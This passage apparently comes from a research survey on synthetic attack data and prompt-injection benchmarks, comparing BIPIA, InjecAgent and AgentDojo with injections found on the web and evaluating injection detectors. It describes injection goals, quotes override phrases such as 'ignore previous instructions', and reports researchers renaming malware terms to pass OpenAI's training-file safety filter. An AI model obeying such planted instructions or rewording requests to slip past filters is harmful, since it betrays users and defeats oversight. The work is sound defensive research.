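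The instructions may partly explain this. OpenAI's safety filter rejected the training file because of words such as "malware", so Rollinson and Polatidis replaced the revealing terms. BankBot became "FinTech" and Locker became "HiddenTech". They then asked the model for records reflecting the realistic behaviour of an Android app of that type. The request no longer included the attacker's goal, so the model had to infer from columns of numbers how an extortionist's app behaves.

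It also had few examples to work from. Rollinson and Polatidis trained it on 50 real records each for BankBot and Locker, in one pass, and on 150 for Airpush/StopSMS, in three passes. They suggest that the extra training helped, but Airpush/StopSMS is also a larger family and behaves differently, so the study can't separate the causes. They also didn't test detectors trained directly on the 50 real records. If those had worked better than detectors trained on several hundred synthetic records, there would have been little reason to generate the synthetic ones.

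The high scores for real plus synthetic data partly reflect success at recognising the model's own output. Rollinson and Polatidis mixed real and synthetic malware before splitting it into training and test sets, so synthetic records make up roughly 23% of the BankBot malware and 14% of the Locker malware in the test sets. Detectors trained only on real data were already close to perfect, which left almost no room for improvement. Rollinson and Polatidis conclude that synthetic records can enrich scarce datasets without harming detection. To show that these records improve detection, a study would have to start with a scarce dataset and test only on real malware.

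### Logs written from a description of an attack

In 2026, Microsoft security researchers described a more ambitious approach. They give a language model a technique from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and a sentence or two about what the attacker did, and the model writes the log entries the attack would have left. If the entries were good enough, engineers could develop a detector without first staging the attack in a laboratory.

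The researchers tried three methods. The first was a series of carefully written prompts. The second was a loop in which one model wrote entries, another criticised them and a third suggested improvements. The third trained a model by rewarding it for entries that resembled real ones. The loop clearly beat the prompts. The third method looked promising but needed far more labelled data than the researchers had.

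They measured success by recall, which here means the share of expected log entries that the model produced, not a detection rate. A language model judged the matches by comparing each program's name, the name of the program that started it, and the meaning of the command. Matching was flexible, so a bare file name could match the same file with its full path.

This tests whether the model can generate the steps an attack involves. It doesn't penalise entries that the real attack would not have produced, so a model that generated every plausible step could score well. It also doesn't test the details that the judge ignores. Microsoft acknowledges that the entries from the loop still differ noticeably from real ones in file paths, command arguments and service names, and that this limits their value for testing detectors. In training data, such differences could become artefacts. The stated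 aim was to produce logs that would trigger detections as a real attacker's would, but the published evaluation includes no detector. The reference logs also came from staged attacks, including ten campaigns run by Microsoft's researchers.

*Knowledge-to-Data* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026), a related study of Wi-Fi attacks, did use a detector. It had four language models generate network traffic from technical documents and a set of statistical rules. It compared this traffic with AWID3, a public dataset recorded on a test network, using several measures of similarity. One was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a feature in the two datasets. Such a measure can show that signal strengths are realistic overall, but the result can look good even if the few attacks are wrong, because 97% of the traffic is normal.

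Kampourakis and colleagues therefore also trained detectors on the synthetic traffic alone and tested them on the recorded traffic, with F1 scores of up to 0.956. How good this is depends on how they averaged the score across classes. If they weighted it by class size, a detector that called everything normal would score about 0.955 on data with that mix. The method also depends on someone having already recorded the attacks, because Kampourakis and colleagues derived the rules from 100,000 records of the dataset they were trying to imitate, not from the language models' general knowledge.

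### Why a fixed form may help

A reverse shell has to open a connection, start a shell and link the two. The operating system imposes these requirements on real and invented attackers alike, so a researcher can write a realistic command without knowing anything about an attacker's motives or patience. Trizna and colleagues analyzed more than a hundred known reverse shells and found that the parts that varied fell into just seven categories.

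A broad goal constrains an attacker's behaviour much less. An employee who wants to steal a design can email it, photograph it or memorise it, and training a detector on synthetic examples of one method does little to help it detect the others. The Android families lie somewhere in between. Ransomware has to stop the owner from using the phone, but that doesn't determine how many system calls it makes.

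Trizna and colleagues chose a narrow technique for a more practical reason. They argue that detectors meant to catch every malicious command raise too many false alarms, and they propose running many narrow detectors side by side. But such a collection covers only the techniques somebody thought to include. For example, a reverse-shell detector would miss an intruder who instead copies files out through the company's own file-sharing service.

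The evidence that narrow techniques transfer better is still indirect. The Google and Android studies differ in their language models, data formats and amounts of training data as well as in the breadth of the attack. Airpush/StopSMS combines two kinds of malware, yet it transferred best of the three families. Google's detector for misused system programs would be a fairer comparison, because it has to detect when legitimate tools are used maliciously, but it was too new for Momeni and colleagues to include in their long-term results.

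A fixed form also helps only if the logs record it. Trizna and colleagues describe a logging tool that captured the start of one reverse shell but not the part that opened the connection. The log showed only an ordinary command to start a shell, which no detector could have distinguished from an administrator's.

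## Prompt injection benchmarks: which attacker goals escape which detectors

A prompt injection is text that an attacker places in something a language model will read, such as an email, a product review or a calendar entry, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. It is most dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning that it can use tools to send messages, move money or change files. A reverse shell must contain certain parts whatever its author wants, but a prompt injection can be a single polite sentence, and the attacker can use it to request anything the agent can do. Researchers who build a test set therefore have few technical constraints to guide them and must decide for themselves what attackers would request.

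Some developers protect agents with a detector, usually a small classifier that reads each tool's output before the agent does and removes whatever looks like an injection. A detector is easy to add because the agent itself stays the same. Developers often choose one by its score on a public benchmark, so the attacker goals that the benchmark's makers invented can determine which detector a real system uses.

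### Three ways to choose a goal

In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023) built the BIPIA benchmark around how the injected instruction relates to the user's request. Some attacks tell the model to do an unrelated task, such as recommending a book. Others change the answer to the user's question, such as by having the model write it backwards or in emoji. Targeted attacks are meant to achieve a specific malicious outcome, such as getting the user to download fake antivirus software. For programming questions, the benchmark also includes passive code attacks, which gather information, and active ones, which alter the user's system or data. It has 30 types of text attack and 20 types of code attack, with five instructions for each type, or 250 goals in all.

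These groups mostly describe changes to the model's output, not what the attacker gains. The benchmark's threat model lists irrelevant responses among the attacker's aims, although a backwards answer has no obvious benefit to anyone. When Yi and colleagues ran the attacks against 25 language models, GPT-4 was the most vulnerable and followed 31% of the injected instructions. Requests for unrelated tasks succeeded less often than the other text attacks, perhaps because they compete with the user's request.

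In *InjecAgent*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) started from the agent's tools instead. They drew nine tools at random from a catalogue of 330 and asked GPT-4 to pick one that could harm the user directly or retrieve the user's private data. GPT-4 then wrote an instruction to use that tool. About 30% of the instructions lacked a detail the tool needed, so they added it by hand. For example, they changed an order to sell 50 units of Bitcoin into an order to sell them for US dollars.

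The final list has 30 goals that harm the user directly and 32 that steal data by retrieving it and emailing it to the attacker. All are consequential actions. In one of the milder examples, a review of a dentist contains an instruction to book an appointment. The procedure makes it likely that an agent could carry out each goal, but not that an attacker would want it to. An attacker would gain little from selling the user's Bitcoin, because the user keeps the dollars, and unlocking a front door helps only an attacker who is nearby. The procedure also uses no record of real attacks, such as the instructions people have planted on public web pages.

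*AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, puts the agent in a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace. It has 97 ordinary user tasks and 629 security tests that pair these tasks with malicious ones. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which uses the benchmark, gives sending calendar events to an outside server as an example of a malicious task. The injected text appears where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. According to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), a program then examines the final state of the simulation and the agent's tool calls to determine whether the attack worked. An attacker's goal must therefore be something the simulated tools can do and a program can verify, which favours actions over subtle changes to an answer.

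### Replaying an agent's tool calls

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a preprint, examines whether benchmark scores predict how well a detector works inside an agent. It covers fifteen publicly available detectors from 2023 to 2026, including PIGuard and Meta's Prompt Guard models, and also uses two general language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, as judges. Each judge receives the user's request and one tool output, and answers yes or no to whether the output contains an attempt to get the assistant to act beyond that request. The probability of a "yes" is the judge's score.

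To measure false alarms, Liu needed tool outputs known to be harmless. AgentDojo includes a correct sequence of tool calls for every user task, and Liu ran these calls without a language model or any attack, which produced 339 harmless outputs. Liu then put an attack in every place where an outsider could write, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Liu had earlier tried searching the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo reformats long text, so the search labelled every output containing one of the attacks as harmless.

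Liu repeated the procedure on τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. τ-bench contains no attacks, so Liu added InjecAgent's instructions to product names, which an outside seller might write. This produced 1,533 harmless outputs and 584 injected ones. The third test used 1,200 harmless and 2,435 injected emails, tables and coding questions from BIPIA.

The table shows the share of injections each detector found when Liu set its threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. The last column shows the share of AgentDojo's user tasks that each detector would interrupt at its default threshold when no attack is present.

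| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | Harmless tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% | – |
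| Llama judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | – |
| TestSavant | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% | 10.3% |
| JasperLS | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% | 97.9% |
| Sentinel v2 | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% | 7.2% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 28.9% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% | 34.0% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% | 12.4% |
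| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 69.1% |

PIGuard is by far the best detector on BIPIA but ranks thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. A developer who chose it for its BIPIA score would catch about one in fifty AgentDojo injections. At its default threshold, PIGuard finds 73% of them but also flags a fifth of the harmless outputs in the same test, including a message confirming a password update, which receives the highest possible score.

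Detector rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo have almost no correlation (0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1). Even the two agent benchmarks agree only weakly, at 0.28. False alarm rates are more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. But a detector's false alarm rate on ordinary prose is a poor predictor of its rate on agent outputs. ProtectAI v2 flags about 1% of business emails but 30% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 67% of τ-bench's.

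The AgentDojo percentages are imprecise. Liu used three versions of the attack text and counted 585 harmless outputs, but these appear to be the same 195 outputs counted three times. With 195 outputs, a 1% false-positive rate allows only one false alarm, so a detector's threshold depends on its few highest-scoring harmless outputs. This is why the Llama judge's detection rate of 55% has a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 75%.

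None of the 195 outputs contains text from outsiders, because Liu attacked every output that does. A detector could therefore do well by flagging outsiders' text whether or not it contains an instruction. To check for this, we can compare false alarms on the 195 with those on all 339 clean outputs, which include the clean versions of the attacked ones. PIGuard's false-alarm rate rises from 20% on the 195 to 29.5% on the full set. Horizon-Labs flags none of the 339 at its default threshold, so flagging outsiders' text is unlikely to explain its lead.

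### Why PIGuard does well on BIPIA

PIGuard's published training data contain 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, some with attacks and some without. Yi and colleagues had divided BIPIA's attack types into a training half and a test half. Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half in PIGuard's data and none from the test half, which is the only half Liu's main results use. PIGuard therefore did not memorise the test attacks, but it was trained on attacks by the same people, inserted in the same way into the same kinds of document, and in some cases into the same emails.

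PIGuard's results on InjecAgent were different. Its training data include 53 of the 62 InjecAgent instructions, but as short prompts rather than as text inside a tool's output. When Liu put the instructions into τ-bench's product names, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one. Only nine instructions were new, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit from training on the same instructions. Still, training on an instruction evidently did not make it easy to detect inside a tool's output.

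Horizon-Labs led both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no text from any of the three attack collections among the agent attacks in its training data. Those attacks are documents and tool outputs with planted instructions. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training data. The evidence for this is suggestive, since only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough to check, and Liu's search would have missed paraphrases.

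### Detection by goal

Liu also grouped BIPIA's injections by the attacker's goal. The table lists the detection rates stated in the preprint's text, with each method's false-positive rate on BIPIA set at 1%. A dash marks a combination with no stated rate.

| Method | Unrelated task | Changed answer | Targeted outcome | Passive code attack | Active code attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 93% | – | – | – | – |
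| Prompt Guard 1 | 39% | – | – | – | – |
| Sheltron | at most 20% | 87% | 88% | – | 16% |
| Qwen judge | at most 20% | 1% | – | 69% | 61% |
| All others | at most 20% | – | – | – | – |

Only PIGuard covered all five groups. Sheltron and the Qwen judge had nearly opposite weaknesses. Sheltron would catch most instructions to disguise an answer or deceive the user but miss most code that tampers with the user's system. The judge would catch most of that code but miss almost every changed answer. Their overall BIPIA scores of 57% and 15% do not show this difference. A developer mainly worried about damage to users' machines would do better with the judge, despite its lower score.

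Unrelated tasks escaped almost every method, but a detector may be right to let them pass. For that reason, *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) removed requests such as book recommendations from a test based on BIPIA. An early version of the test had included them, and much of the detectors' apparent failure came from counting harmless instructions as missed attacks.

Liu and Biswas disagree about what makes an instruction an attack. By Liu's definition, an outsider has taken control of the agent even if the result is only a book recommendation. Biswas gives more weight to the consequences. An email that says "please recommend a good book" may also be an ordinary message to a colleague, and a detector cannot always tell whether the sender meant it for the agent. PIGuard's 93% shows that a detector can learn to flag such requests in BIPIA's documents, but not whether it would also flag ordinary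 requests in a real inbox.

### Separating the goal from format and wording

The three groups of text attacks in BIPIA allow the cleanest comparison of goals, because their instructions go into the same kinds of email and table. Sheltron scores 88% on targeted attacks and at most 20% on unrelated tasks, and the format of the document can't explain that difference. The wording may, because instructions with the same goal tend to use similar phrases, and a detector could recognise "answer in emoji" without being able to spot changed answers in general. Comparisons between text and code attacks are weaker because the surrounding material changes along with the goal, so Sheltron's 16% on active code attacks could reflect trouble with code in general.

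Detectors' results can differ widely between the two agent benchmarks even though the type of goal is the same. Liu classes all of AgentDojo's goals as actions, and InjecAgent's goals, which Liu used on τ-bench, are actions too. Yet Prismor falls from 72% on AgentDojo to 15% on τ-bench, while Sheltron rises from 20% to 95%. According to Liu, Prismor does better on AgentDojo because the attacks there address the model openly, for instance by telling it to ignore its previous instructions, much like the prompts in Prismor's training data. InjecAgent's requests, which are placed inside product names, don't address the model this way.

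Biswas varied the wording of instructions (harmful or harmless) separately from their surroundings (alone or inside a document). The larger Prompt Guard 2 model responded mainly to whether the apparent goal was harmful, and its average score for harmless-sounding instructions was close to zero in both settings. ProtectAI v2 responded mainly to the surroundings, giving harmless-sounding instructions an average score of 0.52 when they stood alone and 0.07 inside a document. Length did not cause the drop, since the score was 0.60 with 600 characters of meaningless padding and 0.007 with the same amount of coherent text.

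Liu also removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs without changing the attacks. This simple change lowered PIGuard's false-positive rate at its default threshold from 20% to 7%, while its detection rate stayed at about 73%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, PIGuard still detected only 3% of the injections.

The wording of the judges' question may affect their results more than the attacker's goal or the format does. Liu's instructions asked whether the text tried to make the assistant "perform actions or tasks the user did not ask for". An order to answer in emoji arguably doesn't fit that description, since the assistant still performs the user's task, so the Qwen judge may have applied the question correctly when it scored 1% on changed answers. The wording does not explain misses on unrelated tasks, which the question explicitly covers. Liu did not try other wordings.

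Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did try four, using Llama-3.1-8B as the judge on three collections of hidden instructions.

| Instructions to the judge | Injections found | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Question that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Question with three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

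Some of this variation reflects a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. When prompted to act as a security analyst, the judge also flagged 91% of BIPIA's harmless emails. But naming the attack in the question more than doubled the detection rate while reducing false alarms, so a better question can improve both. Liu's figures for the Qwen judge therefore apply to one model with one question, and the same model could detect some of the attacks it missed if asked a different question.

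All of Liu's attacks were also fixed in advance. An adaptive attacker would rewrite any instruction that a detector caught, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper limits. The tools were simulated and returned tidy records, whereas real agents also read long documents and messy web pages. On τ-bench, Liu chose where the attacks went, and placing them in a review or a seller's message might have favoured other detectors. The study does not include commercial detectors available only as an online service.

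### Leaving one dataset out

PIGuard's contrasting scores raise the question of how much other detectors' performance depends on familiar data. Fomin measured this for a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations as it processes a prompt. The test used 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, which included hidden instructions, harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), attempts to extract secrets, and ordinary text.

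For ordinary cross-validation, Fomin divided the pooled prompts into five parts, trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, so every dataset contributed to both training and testing. For the leave-one-dataset-out test, Fomin trained the probe on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset and treating two closely related ones as a single dataset. The table shows the AUROC for probes on four language models.

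| Language model | Cross-validation | Leaving one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Cross-validation makes all four probes look almost perfect and hides the differences between them. The lower figures may slightly exaggerate the drop, because they pool scores from 17 separately trained probes that may use different scales. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell. On one mixed collection of attacks and harmless prompts, the Llama probe's accuracy was 94.5% when it had trained on other prompts from the same source and 69.1% when it had not. On another, the difference was about one percentage point.

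Artefacts are likely because six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. For example, a classifier can label all the Enron company's emails harmless by recognising their style, without having learned to detect attacks. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. The prompts therefore contain the information needed for this shortcut, but that does not prove that the attack detector uses it.

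To look for signs of its use, Fomin split the activations into features that are each meant to represent one recognisable pattern, and measured how much each feature's weight depends on any single dataset:

r = min over i of (w₋ᵢ / w)

Here w is the feature's weight in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and w₋ᵢ is its weight when dataset i is left out. A value near 1 means the feature keeps its importance whichever dataset is left out, while a value near or below zero means its importance comes from one dataset. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features in the Llama classifier, 14 had values below 0.5. That cut-off is arbitrary, and the other cut-offs Fomin tried gave between 7 and 28 features.

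When Fomin removed those 14 features, the AUROC barely changed, because other features took over their role. Fomin therefore does not claim that they cause the gap. In a broader intervention, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets. Average accuracy fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Detection improved by 21 points on one collection of malicious emails and worsened by 34 on InjecAgent. The traces of a dataset's origin and the signs of an attack seem to overlap, so removing one damages the other. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

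Accuracy varied widely even between attacks of the same broad kind. InjecAgent and BIPIA both hide instructions in other material, but when Fomin left each out of training, the Llama probe's accuracy was 98.9% on InjecAgent and 63.1% on BIPIA. BIPIA's harmless requests may account for some of the difference, but they can't explain why the probe on the smallest Qwen model found none of InjecAgent's attacks. A leave-one-dataset-out score averages such cases, and accuracy on the next unfamiliar dataset could fall anywhere in the range.

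### From synthetic text to tool outputs

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested a detector whose makers had claimed that it would work on any dataset. Attention Tracker measures how much attention a language model pays to the user's instruction compared with the data it is reading:

focus score = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

A(I) is the attention on the instruction and A(D) is the attention on the data. The method assumes that an injected command lowers the score by drawing attention away from the instruction. It averages the score over a few attention heads, the parts of the model that distribute attention. These heads were chosen beforehand using text written by GPT-4.

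With heads chosen in this way, Attention Tracker had an average AUROC of 0.97 across five language models on a collection of short, single prompts. On AgentDojo the average was 0.57, close to guessing. AgentDojo's inputs are much longer, and in the model that Kawasaki and Lee examined, the focus scores of harmless and malicious inputs largely overlapped. The AgentDojo average comes from only 51 examples in two of the four settings, and individual models ranged from 0.39 to 0.83.

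The detector did better on other attacks, with an AUROC of 0.72 on InjecAgent and 0.89 on malicious emails from a public competition, so training on synthetic text was not a problem everywhere. Human attackers wrote the competition emails, but these emails are closer in form to the short prompts than AgentDojo's records are. Kawasaki and Lee used a language model to write the harmless emails, which may have made the two classes easier to separate.

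Another version of the detector weighs all the attention heads instead of selecting a few. It scored 0.62 on AgentDojo after training on the synthetic text and 0.94 after training on other AgentDojo examples. The model contained useful signals, but the detector had not learned from the synthetic text which ones to use. In one of the models, attention to the user's instruction rose under attack in about 42% of the heads, the opposite of what Attention Tracker assumes.

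### Whether the missed attacks work

A detector that misses many attacks could still be useful if those attacks rarely work. Biswas tested this with 210 BIPIA instructions that asked for changed answers, scams or misinformation. After three detectors had scored them, Biswas gave the documents containing them to two small open language models. Qwen2.5-7B obeyed 41% of the instructions and Qwen2.5-3B obeyed 43%.

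| Detector | Target model | Success of missed attacks | Success of caught attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 7B | 38% | 46% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3B | 43% | 43% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 7B | 44% | 37% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 3B | 41% | 45% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 7B | 42% | 27% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 3B | 44% | 18% |

Attacks that the two larger detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught. These detectors let through between 53% and 68% of the attacks that worked. The smallest detector caught only 11 attacks, too few for a meaningful comparison.

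This result is less certain because the detectors process only the first 512 tokens, or word fragments, of each input, and Biswas put every instruction at the end of its document. In a document longer than that, a detector would have missed the instruction regardless of the attack's strength. Biswas reports a median input length of 19 tokens and a maximum of 206, which would rule this out, but those figures are hard to reconcile with BIPIA's documents. Yi and colleagues give their average length as 545 for emails and 1,744 for tables, presumably in characters.

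Success also depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Both models followed every instruction to replace words with emoji, but only a third to a half of those to encode or translate the answer. None of the test's categories required the model to use a tool, so these rates can't be applied to attacks that make an agent send money or forward files.

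## Prompt injection on the public web: invented goals compared with observed ones

BIPIA, InjecAgent and AgentDojo invented their attackers' goals in 2023 and 2024, when nobody had counted real attacks on a large scale. Since then, enough people have planted instructions for language models on public web pages that we can compare the invented goals with real ones. Three groups published measurements in 2026.

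### A search of 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They added 3,346 results from Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for connected machines and so find servers that no web page links to.

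The researchers collected phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" from earlier research and varied the wording to get 3,963 search phrases. These returned 31,206 matches, many of them in tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers sorted the matches, some of them in groups, and kept those that served as instructions to an AI system. That left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages across 2,042 hosts. Of these injections, 12,075 came from Common Crawl, where about eight pages in every million contained one.

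The reviewers then labelled each injection by its goal. An injection could have several labels, so the counts add up to more than the number of injections.

| Goal | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions for an unclear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
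| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Almost all the disruptive injections are instructions to produce nonsense, such as random numbers or the word "cabbage" five million times. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but by the host counts, at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts had both. One injection combines an instruction to produce random numbers with a declaration that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their intellectual property. Its writer presumably uses the nonsense to keep scrapers away. Like BIPIA's categories, the "disruption" label leaves out this purpose.

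The people behind these injections also differ from the attackers in the benchmarks. AgentDojo's attackers are outsiders, but in the Common Crawl data, site operators wrote 81% of the injections themselves, typically to address machines they had not invited. Another 18% came from contributors, such as people posting job advertisements, and 2% from users leaving comments.

These figures are a poor measure of how many people have each goal, because a site can repeat one message on every page. One template, which asks for a story, accounts for 1,463 injections on only two hosts. Another, which tells the model to return a fixed piece of text indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the total.

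Khodayari and colleagues had 13 language models summarise pages containing 100 different injections, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the injection in only 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models read pages as plain text, which removes the clues that a message was hidden from human readers.

### Pranks, search manipulation and a fraudulent advertisement

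In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google describes a similar search of several Common Crawl releases, each with two to three billion pages. Its researchers looked for common injection phrases, used the company's Gemini model to judge whether the text was out of place on the page, and checked the remaining cases by hand.

Most of the injections fell into four groups:

- harmless pranks, such as telling an assistant to tweet like a bird
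- guidance for AI summaries, such as a request to add relevant context
- search manipulation, which tries to make assistants favour one business over its competitors
- deterrence of AI crawlers, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading

The researchers also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete a user's files. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes prompts written to make an AI collect credentials and email them to the attacker. According to Google, most of the prompts' authors appeared to be individuals running experiments or playing pranks, and few used the advanced techniques that security researchers had already published.

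Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The number of pages also varies between releases, and Google does not state whether it adjusted for this.

The third measurement comes from Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) describes twelve cases from the company's monitoring data, along with an advertisement that Unit 42 had first reported in December 2025. It does not give the search method or the number of pages and injections behind its percentages. The most common goals were producing irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Search manipulation and restricting AI access each accounted for 8.1%, and unauthorised payments for 6.2%. One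 chart description gives 5.5% for content moderation, but the shares add up to almost 100% only with 9.5%.

The advertisement offered "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an automated reviewer approve it, including invisible text, encoded text and instructions in several languages. The seller had an obvious financial motive and took far more trouble than the pranksters. Still, Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working advertisement checker.

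The researchers also judge similar messages differently. Unit 42 rates severity by the damage a command would do if it worked, so it counts a hidden instruction for an AI to delete its database as critical. Google considers a simple command to delete files unlikely to succeed and compares it with the pranks. Both judgements are reasonable, but neither shows what the message's author wanted.

### Invented and observed goals side by side

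The table compares the three benchmarks with the three measurements. The shares are calculated from the counts by Khodayari and colleagues, and they overlap. A dash means there is no separate count.

| Found in | Goal | Invented example | Observed example | Share of observed injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Spoil or change the output | BIPIA: write the answer backwards | Return random numbers | 55.0% |
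| Both | Promote a product, source or person | BIPIA: get the user to download fake antivirus software | Write only positive reviews | 9.9% |
| Both | Damage a system or its data | BIPIA: code that alters the user's system | Delete files or database tables | 1.0% |
| Both | Steal data | InjecAgent: email private data to the attacker | Reveal passwords or access keys | 0.1% |
| Both | Take money | AgentDojo: misuse a simulated bank account | Send 5,000 dollars through PayPal | – |
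| Invented only | Misuse personal services or devices | InjecAgent: unlock a door | None reported | – |
| Observed only | Restrict copying or training | None | Do not train on this content | 26.6% |
| Observed only | Identify AI bots | None | Include a set phrase in a job application | 20.1% |
| Observed only | Pass an automated advertisement review | None | Approve a fraudulent advertisement | – |
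| Observed only | Improve an AI summary | None | Add relevant context | – |

The benchmarks include most of the harmful goals observed on the public web but miss the conflict between websites and scrapers. Leaving aside payments, goals found in both the benchmarks and the observed injections account for 55% to 66% of those injections, and the figure can't be more exact because the labels overlap. The estimate also depends on counting a request for random numbers as the same goal as BIPIA's request for a backwards answer, even though many of the observed messages were probably meant to keep scrapers away.

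InjecAgent and AgentDojo concentrate on harmful actions, which are much rarer on the web. Commands to damage systems and attempts to steal data together make up at most 1.1% of the injections and appear on at most 1.7% of the hosts. In Unit 42's data, destruction and unauthorised payments alone account for about 20%. Repeated messages do not explain this gap, since the share is small whether we count injections or hosts. Palo Alto Networks' monitoring may pick up more malicious sites than a general web archive does. Until researchers explain such differences, benchmark makers cannot use either figure to decide how often each goal should appear.

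### Biases in collecting real attacks

Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, many of which were orders to ignore earlier instructions, so their finding that 99% of injections try to replace the model's current task was close to inevitable. They conclude from it that a defence should first look for such attempts. Their search would not have matched a polite request that reads like part of the page. They acknowledge that they may have missed disguised or non-English injections and describe their count as a lower bound.

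Counts also depend on the definition of an injection. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, searched the headers of 217 million archived web responses, which servers send with a page but browsers do not display. Nearly 8,000 sites used headers to address AI agents, but Andrews counted only 30 injection attempts. Andrews' result shows that most sites that address AI agents this way are not trying to hijack them. Khodayari and colleagues counted 7,887 injections in headers, where they accepted every match without further review. They also searched more pages and used Censys and Shodan, so the two counts do not necessarily conflict.

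Some of the apparent attackers are researchers. According to IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*, one site in Andrews' scan was a honeypot, a trap built to study how agents behave. It contained an instruction to run a command that downloads a legitimate security scanner. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections that served as honeypots. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten real examples published by the security company Forcepoint. One contains a request for a secret key and the words "Do not spit out the flag". A flag is the hidden text that players look for in hacking contests, so this injection may come from an exercise.

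Adding up the vendors' cases would not give a reliable total either. Forcepoint and Unit 42 both describe an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, and they may have found the same page.

Public archives also leave out the places where an agent can do the most harm: they contain no private email or company documents, and Common Crawl has little social media. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns of attacks through the many data sources an office assistant reads, and some of these attacks need no action by the user. A malicious site can also show its instructions only to AI agents and send an archive's crawler a harmless page.

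Attacks that become public may not be typical. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) points out that skilled attackers' successes may never be disclosed.

Benchmarks can also be compared with reported vulnerabilities. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, used nine characteristics of an attack to compare nine benchmarks with six vulnerabilities in real systems. The vulnerabilities varied widely, and most of the benchmarks covered only a small part of that range. However, a vulnerability shows what an attacker could do, and someone may have reported it before any criminal used it.

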